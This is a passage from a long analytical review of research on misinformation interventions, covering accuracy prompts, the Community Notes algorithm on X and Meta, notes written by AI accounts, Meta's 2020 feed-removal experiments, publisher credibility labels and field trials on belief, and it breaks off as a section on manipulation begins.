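The evidence for the habit account is mixed. Prompts reduced sharing among active sharers of misinformation on both Facebook and Twitter, so habit does not stop people from responding to them. In the Twitter experiments, the estimated effect was smaller for people who had shared the most beforehand, as the habit account predicts, but the difference could have been due to chance. The brief effect of each prompt also fits the habit account, because the rewards for sharing remain after the reminder wears off. It fits the inattention theory equally well if something else in the feed quickly draws people's attention away from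 accuracy.

Butler and colleagues came closer to reproducing the rewards of social media. They gave 1,387 Americans a simulated feed and asked them to gain as many followers as possible. The follower count changed as participants liked and shared posts, though it had no value outside the study. Most experiments show people far more false news than they would normally see, so the researchers varied the share of false posts, which made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the feed. The nudge reduced the odds of sharing a false post by about 30% and did not measurably change the sharing of true ones. Its effect did not differ significantly between the three feeds, so prompts seem to work even when false posts are less common.

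The nudge had no significant effect on which posts people liked. In an earlier experiment that Butler and colleagues describe, people given accuracy prompts liked slightly more false posts than the comparison group. Platforms use likes to decide which posts to show to others, so a person who likes a false story without sharing it still helps it spread, and gives whoever posted it the reward that Ceylan and Wood hold responsible for the habit.

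## Notes written by users, and how many false posts get one

Unlike accuracy prompts, warning labels depend on somebody checking posts. Professional fact-checkers no longer do this for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. Meta, which owns all three, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would drop its partnership with outside fact-checkers there. It turned to volunteers who write notes on posts, and adopted the open-source algorithm that X uses to choose which notes to show (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025).

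Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the old programme had led to "too much censorship", according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Professional fact-checkers reject that claim but still work with Meta in other countries.

Before the change, Meta showed a post to fewer people when a fact-checker rated it false. Mündges (2026), who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta does not do this to posts with notes. A note can therefore help only if people read it and then believe or share the post less.

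### How X decides which notes to show

A note on X goes through four steps.

1. A volunteer who has enrolled as a contributor finds a post misleading and writes a short correction, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Ordinary users cannot see it yet.
3. An algorithm estimates from these ratings how helpful the note seems to people who usually disagree with each other.
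4. If the estimate passes a threshold, X shows the note to everyone under the post.

A simple majority vote would let whichever political side had more volunteers decide. X's published description of the algorithm avoids this with a formula that predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + l + q + v·w

The first term, μ, is the average of all ratings, with "helpful" counting as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater's leniency, l, is how much more generous the rater is than others. The note's quality, q, is how highly raters in general rate the note. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, v, by the note's viewpoint, w, so the formula predicts a higher rating when the two have the same sign and a lower one when they have opposite signs.

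The algorithm uses matrix factorisation to find the values of all these numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, without being given information on who is on the left or the right. People who keep rating notes the same way end up with viewpoints of the same sign. The decision then depends mainly on q, which has to reach 0.40 in the core version of the model, and the note needs at least five ratings. X has since added further versions for particular groups and topics.

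Suppose, for example, that the average rating μ is 0.4, no rater is especially lenient or harsh, and raters belong to two sides with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Invented note | Side A: rated helpful | Side B: rated helpful | Overall approval | Quality (q) | Viewpoint (w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one side | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91% | 0.15 | 0.45 | Not shown |
| Popular with both | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% | 0.45 | 0.05 | Shown |

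For the first note, the formula has to predict 1.0 for side A, so 0.4 + q + w = 1.0, and 0.1 for side B, so 0.4 + q − w = 0.1. Adding the two equations gives q = 0.15. The algorithm attributes most of the note's popularity to its viewpoint. X therefore does not show it, although a larger share of raters liked it than liked the second note.

In this example, q equals the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.4, so a note passes only if that average reaches 80%. Even if everyone on one side approves, at least 60% of the other side must approve. The real calculation is stricter because it also shrinks the estimates towards zero, and shrinks quality more than viewpoint.

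The same arithmetic lets either side block a note, even a correct one, by rating it unhelpful. DiResta, a researcher who studies online rumours, describes such a case in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Raters reached no consensus on notes about a "0/24,000 votes" rumour involving the candidate Spencer Pratt, even though county records contradicted the rumour and a federal prosecutor had looked into it and found nothing.

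### What a note does to a post's spread

When X introduced the notes, it ran an experiment and reported that they made users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. Two outside teams have since estimated the effect from public data.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. X eventually showed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose notes never passed the threshold for being shown. They chose the weights so that the combination matched the noted post's history of views, replies, likes and reposts up to the moment the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the two after that moment.

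In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each post that got a visible note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how reposting of each changed after the note appeared.

| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
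|---|---|---|
| Reposts (Chuai and colleagues) | −61.2% | −14.9% |
| Reposts (Slaughter and colleagues) | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes (Slaughter and colleagues) | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies (Slaughter and colleagues) | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views (Slaughter and colleagues) | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because most of the sharing happens before the note arrives. If a note cuts later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by 11.6%, then only about a quarter of the reposts (11.6 / 46.1) were still to come when it appeared. Views are less concentrated in the early hours, and by the same calculation about 41% of them were still to come. The note prevented few of these. On these averages, more than a third of a noted post's views came after the note appeared, so a fair number of readers could see the correction.

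Both teams compared noted posts with posts whose proposed notes were not approved. This could overstate the notes' effect, because raters agree most easily about blatant falsehoods, which people might have stopped sharing sooner anyway. When Slaughter and colleagues used only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, the results hardly changed. Both teams also ran placebo tests, which found no effect where there should have been none.

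Neither team could observe beliefs. Slaughter and colleagues mention an internal analysis by X in which users agreed less with a misleading post if they saw a note on it, but warn that users may only have become less willing to show support in public. That is plausible, since reposts and likes fell much more than replies did. Their data also suggest that notes had more influence on people who received a post through a chain of reposts than on those who got it directly from its author, perhaps because an author's own followers share the author's beliefs or feel more loyal.

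Some users also delete their posts after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. In an earlier version of their paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), users had deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes and 9.8% of those without. Another team estimates that a note raises the chance of deletion by 32%, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers*.

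Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced reposting less on political and health posts and on posts from accounts with many followers, though the reduction was still substantial. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 55.1% after a note on right-leaning posts and by 41.8% on left-leaning ones. They had expected notes to have less effect on right-leaning posts, since Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful. The result does not establish that conservatives respond more to notes in general, because posts that get a successful note are not a random sample of either side's false posts.

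### How long notes take

Chuai and colleagues found a median time of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and an average of 62.9 hours because some notes took days. A typical noted post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. Slaughter and colleagues divided noted posts into four equal groups by delay, and the notes' benefit shrank steadily from the shortest delay to the longest.

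| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in reposts over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

In the group with the slowest notes, views grew 13.6% more than expected after the note, and replies grew 27.0% more. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that late notes may draw attention to old posts. The extra readers would at least see the correction beside the post.

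Chuai and colleagues also calculated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%, more than three times the actual reduction. Notes that appeared after more than 24 hours would have made no detectable difference. Speed therefore affects the total more than wording does, although Slaughter and colleagues found that notes in simple language were associated with somewhat larger reductions.

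These figures are for 2023 and 2024. X has since shortened the time it takes to run the algorithm and display a note, and it now automatically attaches an approved note to other posts with the same image or link.

### How many false posts get one

Both studies cover only posts on which somebody had proposed a note, and most proposed notes never appear. In the 2024 version of their study, Chuai and colleagues found that X had shown 10.1% of proposed notes. The share of all false posts that carry a note is harder to establish because nobody has a full list of false posts, so researchers look for notes on falsehoods that professionals have already identified.

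The most recent count of this kind comes from NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news publishers and data about false claims, and so has a commercial interest in professional judgement. In October 2026 it announced that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, but the percentage refers to posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). NewsGuard sampled posts spreading 27 false claims, and for 23 of those claims (85%) the posts had no notes.

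The news agency AFP reported that 13 posts had notes but did not give the sample size (EconoTimes, *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says*, 2026). If those 13 posts were the remaining 6.9%, the sample contained 188 or 189 posts. That is a small sample, chosen by one company, on the subject raters find hardest to agree about. Four of the claims came from Elon Musk, who owns X, and none of those posts had a note.

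Other counts have found more notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), which campaigns for stricter moderation, found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election showed no accurate note, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024). X defended its high bar for showing notes. The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis (2026) looked for notes on posts that AFP's American fact-checkers had debunked since April 2025, and published the result in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*.

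| Sample of false or misleading posts | Platform | Share with a note |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard: midterm election claims, 2026 | X | 6.9% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate: 2024 election | X | 26% |
| Mantzarlis: posts debunked by AFP since April 2025 | X | 20.5% |
| Mantzarlis: posts debunked by AFP since April 2025 | Instagram | 3.0% |

The counts on X are not comparable enough to tell whether coverage has fallen. AFP checks claims on many subjects, and some of the posts it checked had been online for over a year, which gave contributors more time to agree on a note. But in every sample, most debunked posts appeared to have no visible correction. The implied truth effect could therefore apply to many posts, though Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether notes cause it.

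### Meta's own figures

Meta reports more encouraging numbers. In September 2026 it announced that more than 1.4 million people in the United States had signed up as contributors, that they had written more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people had seen a note in July. A spokesperson told Mantzarlis that Meta now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labelled under the old fact-checking programme.

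Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the number of fact-checking labels in the European Union, where Meta still uses fact-checkers' verdicts. Meta reported labeling 49.34 million pieces of content there in 2025. The labels far outnumber the notes because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's verdict onto duplicates of the same claim, while each copy of a noted post needs its own note, which raters must agree on separately. Meta's claim to have doubled the number of labels is hard to reconcile with these figures, unless it is counting only the posts that fact-checkers rated themselves and not the copies.

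Not all of the 50,000 notes correct falsehoods, either. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms and used a language model to sort them by subject. About a quarter were about US politics. Many of the notes gave unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking a fact, but some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to forbid fact-checkers from flagging.

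### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI accounts write notes, which human contributors then rate in the usual way. The free-market think tank R Street examined the first seven months in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). By March 2026, 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
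| Judged helpful, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |

About 20% of notes from AI accounts and 13% of notes from people ever got a verdict (the first row divided by the second). Raters were more likely to reach a decision on the AI notes, and the decision was more likely to be favourable. Raters praised the notes' directness, sources and neutral tone, and most often criticised them as unnecessary. The comparison does not show that AI would do better on the same posts, because the AI accounts and the human contributors may have chosen different ones.

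AI notes did not get a verdict significantly faster. AI can save the time someone takes to notice a post and draft a correction, but the note still has to wait for human raters. The R Street Institute proposes directing raters to notes by the writers with the best records, and estimates this could nearly double the number of corrections that readers see. This would work for notes that few people have rated, but it would do little for a note that many people have rated and disagree about, like those on the Los Angeles rumour, because more ratings from the same two camps would not change the note's quality score.

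AI accounts have since come to write a much larger share of the notes X shows. Based on the figures above, they wrote about 14% of the notes shown in the seven months to March. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them. Mündges takes the May figure from a count by Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, and worries that human volunteers will lose interest if X rarely publishes their notes.

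### The case for notes

Supporters of notes argue that people may trust them more than fact-checkers. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which half of American adults, including 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats, said that fact-checkers were biased. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs tested whether notes avoid this problem. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 misleading and accurate posts, with either a simple flag or a note that explained what was wrong. People on both sides of politics found the notes more trustworthy than the flags, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts.

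However, most of that advantage came from the explanation, not from ordinary users having written it. A professional label with a sentence of explanation might do as well. In Horne's experiment, a warning from other users lowered trust in false posts about as much as one from fact-checkers.

Crowds also seem able to judge accuracy. Slaughter and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which groups of only 15 people identified misinformation as accurately as professionals. Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects against volunteers on one side using notes to attack the other, and may also make corrections easier to accept. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* that people turned to a narrower range of political information after another user tagged their posts as false, and that collective verification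 weakened this reaction.

No company employee or fact-checking organisation decides what is true in users' notes, but the platform still has a lot of influence because it sets the threshold for showing a note and can change it. Draft notes can also spread false claims before anyone has approved them. CJR, a magazine about journalism, describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston to 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

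Openness is the strongest argument for X's version. X publishes its code, the notes and the ratings, so outsiders can measure how well the system works. Most of the criticism above depends on that data. Meta has adopted the algorithm but is less open. It publishes a page with about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, and Mantzarlis had to collect the rest from a data feed behind that page.

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, judged that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. It also noted that Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's, which the board took to include each note's full text, ratings and status history. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what it plans to share.

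In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. People can sign up to write notes, but Meta will not show the notes to the public during the test, and professional fact-checking will continue. Meta has not said how many false posts would need a note, or how quickly, for the test to count as a success.

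## Whether beliefs change on live platforms

Most false posts never get a label or a note, and many notes arrive late. The effect of corrections on belief across a whole platform is therefore much smaller than their effect on the people who see them. A rough formula is

average fall in belief = c · t · x

Here x is the fall in belief among people who see a label, c is the share of false posts that get one, and t is the share of those posts' viewers who see the post after the label appears.

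This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a label reduces belief in a false headline by 8.3 percentage points, the average fall in survey experiments if 30% of people would otherwise believe it. Suppose also that a platform labels 7% of false posts, about the share with notes in NewsGuard's midterm sample, and that half of those posts' viewers see them after the label appears. Average belief in false posts would then fall by 0.07 × 0.5 × 8.3, or about 0.3 points, from 30% to 29.7%.

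The true figure could be higher. About a fifth of the posts on X that AFP had debunked carried notes. At that rate, belief would fall by 0.9 points, and by more if the platform checked its most popular posts first. But the figure could also be lower, because many people scroll past labels without noticing them. If belief in unlabelled posts also rose by only 0.3 points, the whole benefit would disappear.

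Trials can hardly detect changes this small. If each participant judged one headline, researchers would need about 365,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 30% to 29.7%. Asking everyone about 20 headlines would reduce that to about 18,000 at best. A trial of labels could therefore find no effect even if every label worked on the people who saw it. A trial that removes false posts altogether is a stronger test.

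### Removing the sources of false stories

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that academic researchers ran with Meta around the 2020 presidential election. They first measured how much Americans saw from untrustworthy sources, defined as pages, groups, accounts and websites that Meta's fact-checkers had found posting falsehoods at least twice.

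Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, summarises the figures in an article on the university's website. For the median user, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of content on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users, about 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. The average user in that group therefore saw about 13 times as much of this content as the average user outside the group. For the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

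Nearly 16,000 users agreed to take part in the experiment. For three months, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of a randomly chosen half, which cut their exposure to such posts by about 70%. The researchers found no measurable difference between the two groups on any of ten outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, political polarisation and trust in the media. The same was true of users who had seen the most of this content beforehand, although the estimates for them were less precise.

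Removing a post should help a reader at least as much as labelling it, because people who have read a warning still partly believe the claim. Labelling the same posts would then have changed beliefs even less than removing them did. But a label also tells people that the claim is false, so it might correct a belief they picked up from television or friends, which removing a post cannot do.

In the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests that nothing changed because people who see a lot of this content already hold strong views and may look for material that supports them. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, published by CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, describes evidence that fits this explanation. Exposure to two networks that spread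 deceptive content for money initially seemed strongly linked to outcomes such as how well people told true from false, but the link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for what those people were like beforehand.

### Objections to the experiment

Rizoiu calls the experiment good science but warns that platforms may use it to argue that moderation is pointless. One objection is that the researchers could count a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it. The fact-checkers published roughly 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, and Meta's software matched such verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million pieces of content over the year. The researchers counted any source the fact-checkers missed as trustworthy. State-backed influence campaigns, for example, switch accounts often enough to avoid a second verdict.

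The comparison group's feed was also unusual. Around early November 2020, Facebook introduced 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods to all users. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these measures reduced misinformation in feeds during a companion experiment, and Rizoiu puts the reduction at around 24%. If the same applied here, a 70% cut would have removed only 53% of what people normally saw (0.70 × 0.76). That is still a large cut, and the measures were in place for only part of the three months.

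Outsiders cannot work out the exact effect because most of the measures are secret. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, a leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol describes only 12 of the 63. Some of the 12 reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how confident Facebook's software was that the post contained hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70% likely to be incitement would lose 70% of its distribution.

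Rizoiu also points out that Facebook removed only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, or around 270 over three months. People form their political views over decades, so losing 270 posts may not have changed them.

Research on exposure to single falsehoods suggests that short posts may have little effect on belief. Schmid and Bauer (2026), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, pooled 14 studies with 18,115 participants, comparing people who saw false health claims with people who did not. Seeing the claims raised belief by 0.24 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.41 for longer texts but only 0.06 for short statements, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance.

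Under the signal detection model, if 30% of people would believe a claim anyway, a short statement would raise that to about 32% and a longer text to about 45%. Most posts in a feed are short, so removing or labelling them may have little effect on belief. An article or long video could do more harm, although people see fewer of these.

The participants were also volunteers, who may differ from people who would refuse to join a study. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements depended on Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* (2026), they agreed in advance that Meta could not interfere with publication. The project's independent evaluator nevertheless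 described the arrangement as "independence by permission". The researchers registered their outcomes beforehand, which makes it harder to select convenient results, but nobody outside Meta could repeat the experiment.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues conclude only that immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs are unlikely. They also acknowledge that their intervention "is no longer possible" in the United States, where Meta has since ended the fact-checking programme the intervention relied on, and that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". The figure of 1.1% may therefore be out of date.

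### Other changes to the feed

The same collaboration changed Facebook feeds in several other ways during the 2020 election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* covers one of these experiments, on 23,377 users. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* and *The 2020 election on Facebook*, from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, summarise two others.

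| Change to the feed | Content from untrustworthy sources | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Remove untrustworthy sources | Fell by about 70% | No measurable change in belief or the other outcomes |
| Remove reshared posts | Fell by 30.6% | Knew less about the news; no significant change in political attitudes |
| Show newest posts first instead of ranking them | Rose | No change in political knowledge or attitudes |
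| Cut posts from like-minded sources by a third | Not given | No measurable change in eight attitudes, including belief in false claims |

Removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half, so people saw less true information as well as less false information. A platform that restricts posts to reduce false claims can therefore leave its users less informed.

These experiments share most of the weaknesses of the first, so agreement between them is weaker support than it seems. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) uses data from outside Meta's experiments, combining repeated surveys of the same Americans with records of their online activity during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.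 Garrett did not assign anyone to use social media, so the result cannot rule out an effect. But if using these platforms does little to people's beliefs, then labels on some of the posts there cannot do much either.

### Ratings of publishers in people's browsers

Source credibility labels avoid the problem of coverage because one rating applies to everything a publisher posts. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested these labels in May and June 2020. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. In social media feeds and search results, the extension put a green shield beside links to reliable sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. Users could click a shield to read why the site had its rating.

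The researchers surveyed 3,337 people twice, about three weeks apart, and recorded which news sites 968 of them visited. Of those offered the incentive, 95% had the extension working at the start and 80% still had it working in the last week, so the null result is not simply due to people failing to see the labels.

On average, people with the labels visited unreliable sites as often as before. They believed widely circulated falsehoods about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement as much as people without the labels did, and trusted the media no more. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect on belief of 0.07 standard deviations, which under the signal detection model would be a fall from 30% to about 28%. The trial could therefore have detected a change much smaller than the 8.3 points found in surveys for labels on particular posts, but not one as small as 0.3 points.

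The two kinds of label differ because a red shield does not identify which of a site's stories are false. The shields also could not have helped most people much, since more than 65% of the 968 participants had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and only 1.5% got news whose average NewsGuard rating was unreliable. Participants may also have seen posts without labels in phone apps, where a browser extension does not work.

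Aslett and colleagues then looked separately at the tenth of participants with the worst news diets. The labels raised their average reliability score by 5.4%. After 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging for the extension and the free labels disappeared, the score was 8.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. This could mean that people learned which sites to avoid. But the group contained fewer than 100 people, and the researchers had not planned the analysis. Even if the labels did nothing, a researcher who tested ten such groups would find at least one significant difference about 40% of the time. The result is still worth following up because these are the people who most need the labels.

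### Shares that users abandon

Platforms report much larger effects on sharing. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works*, Meta says that at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a warning that a fact-checker has found it false. The figure for Spain is 59%. TikTok reports that 30.95% of users in Europe chose not to share a video after a warning about unverified content in the first half of 2025. Both the platforms and Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation that takes part in Meta's programme, have an interest in these numbers.

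Nobody outside the companies can check how they counted. The figures also have no comparison group, and some people would give up at any extra screen. Suppose 20% of users would abandon a share after a screen with only the question "Are you sure?" Of every 100 attempts to share, 80 would go through with that screen and 47 with Meta's warning, so the fact-checkers' verdict would reduce sharing by 41% instead of 53%. That would still be larger than the 24.7% average reduction in survey experiments, perhaps because the warning interrupts people just as they are about to share.

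The abandoned shares show that people respond to warnings outside surveys, but not what those people believe, since someone may cancel a share to avoid embarrassment while still believing the claim.

### Misleading stories that nobody flags

Warning labels target false claims, but accurate stories can also mislead. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much false stories and accurate but misleading ones each discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine.

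1. They showed survey participants the headlines of 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each changed their intention to get vaccinated.
2. They used ratings by other people and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021.
3. They combined each link's predicted effect with the number of users who had viewed it.

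The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was harmful, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Links that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%.

CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* that flagged links lowered predicted vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

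Flagged vaccine links received 8.7 million views on Facebook, or about 0.037 for each of its roughly 233 million American users. Seeing a false claim about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points. On this estimate, labels that worked perfectly on every flagged link would have prevented an average drop of about 0.056 points per user (0.037 × 1.5).

One *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that officials were investigating. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a link never open it. Fact-checkers could not have rated the headline false, because the doctor had died. Allen suggests moderation through user-written notes, which could have added the missing context.

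The 46-fold estimate concerns predicted intentions, and the researchers did not measure what Facebook users believed. Because it adds up views, it also assumes that each additional headline discourages people about as much as the first, which may overstate the effect of stories that people saw many times. It covers one subject over three months, when news about rare deaths after vaccination was widespread. Even if the ratio were ten times too high, unflagged stories would still have done more than four times as much harm as flagged ones.

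This could also explain the null results of 2020. If misleading stories from respectable outlets cause most of the harm, Meta left the main source of harm in place when it removed only repeat offenders. But nobody has made the same calculation for election claims, where the mix of stories may be different.

### Trials in which beliefs improved

Some field experiments have found no change in beliefs, but *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) did find one. The experiment used a custom phone app to alter what people saw on X. One group no longer saw posts by political leaders, a second also lost posts that mentioned them, and a third kept its ordinary feed. Both changes reduced the amount of low-credibility and highly partisan content people saw and reshared. Participants also became less susceptible to misinformation and more accurate about facts.

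This conflicts with the Facebook experiment, in which cutting exposure changed no beliefs. The source of the posts could explain the difference. Obscure websites may mostly repeat what their readers already think, whereas a political leader can tell supporters what to think about a new issue. Hiding leaders' posts also removes false claims that no fact-checker has flagged. But people who install such an app are again volunteers, and they may notice that politicians are missing from their feed and guess what the researchers expect.

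Another approach is to add accurate information. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, bought Instagram adverts aimed at Americans who did not follow or engage with news outlets. The adverts were 10- to 15-second videos with verified facts about climate change, vaccines or elections, or advice on spotting manipulative arguments. The researchers assigned users by birth month to get the videos or not, then showed both groups a one-question poll. The results favoured the videos in 46 of 48 such tests, and 40 of those 46 results were statistically significant.

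On average, people who got the videos were 2.80 times as likely as the others to answer in line with them, and 4.62 times as likely when the videos rebutted claims that the 2020 election was fraudulent. These figures are presumably odds ratios, and they are very large for a silent video of a few seconds. On climate change, the effect lasted in two of the three experiments with later polls, and the last poll was 229 days after the video.

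Selection could account for much of this. The adverts reached about 2.5 million accounts, of which 690,470 watched at least half of a video, and 40,584 of those then answered a poll. People who already accept that the climate is changing are more likely to watch that much of a video about it. If they were 2.8 times as likely, the average result could have arisen without the videos persuading anyone. If they were 1.4 times as likely, an odds ratio of 2 would remain. Wertz and colleagues did not measure what people believed beforehand, so they do not make strong causal claims.

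People who already follow sources of false claims are harder to reach this way. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, showed adverts to X users who followed prominent spreaders of health misinformation. The adverts asked them to follow either the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a group of scientists who explain health research, and drew 296 clicks from 28,582 views. The researchers could count new followers only for the scientists, who gained three from about 14,500 views.

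Videos that teach people to recognise manipulation have also had disappointing results outside the laboratory. In one of the trials in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, researchers showed such a video to a large group of Twitter users in 2021. In both that group and the comparison group, 0.47% of the links users posted led to unreliable sites. In a follow-up survey, the researchers also did not find the improvement in judgement they had expected from earlier work.

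### What trials on individual users leave out

All of these trials compare people who use the same platform at the same time. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that the trials miss a slower effect. When a platform's ranking system gives some messages more views, people learn what spreads and post more of it, which gradually changes what everybody can see. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand users doesn't change the supply of posts, so its null result does not show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed for years.

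The same argument applies to labels, because a correction may discourage the author of a false claim even if it persuades no reader. Maldita.es describes research by three Italian universities on 55 members of parliament, which found that those publicly corrected by fact-checkers made fewer false claims afterwards. It also cites work led by the economist Julia Cagé, which found that people were twice as likely to delete a post after fact-checkers rated it false, and less likely to spread falsehoods later.

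*It's the algorithm*, a large field study comparing several interventions, concludes that platforms and researchers should shift their attention from informing users to changing what algorithms show them. Trials that randomise individual users will not show the full effect of either labels or ranking changes. A platform could instead introduce a measure in some countries or language communities before others and compare the false claims that people post and believe in each. Far fewer users would need to notice a label in such a trial, because any change in what people post would also reach readers who never saw one.

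## When labels and nudges count as manipulation

Changing everybody's feed would influence even readers who never notice a label, which is both a reason to do it and the main reason to worry about it. Whoever designs the page decides which post comes first, which posts carry a notice and how many taps it takes to share one. Users don't see the feed they would otherwise have had, so they have nothing to compare theirs with. Because they still read and choose for themselves, whatever they end up believing feels like their own conclusion. Unlike someone who faces a ban or a fine, they may never find out that there is anything to complain about.

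A label or nudge may still be manipulative when its designer means well, because the same tools work for other purposes. A ranking change that slows a false rumour about a vaccine could equally slow a true story about the company that runs the platform. The philosopher Schmidt sets out a version of this objection to government nudges. Citizens can see a tax or a mandate and argue about it, but a nudge is easier to miss, so it is harder to keep under democratic control. Users have even less control over a private company, because they cannot vote it out.

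The trials on live platforms suggest that this power over belief is often small. But even a weak influence can be morally wrong, and people who object to labels and nudges often call them manipulative. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as manipulation.

### Three accounts of manipulation

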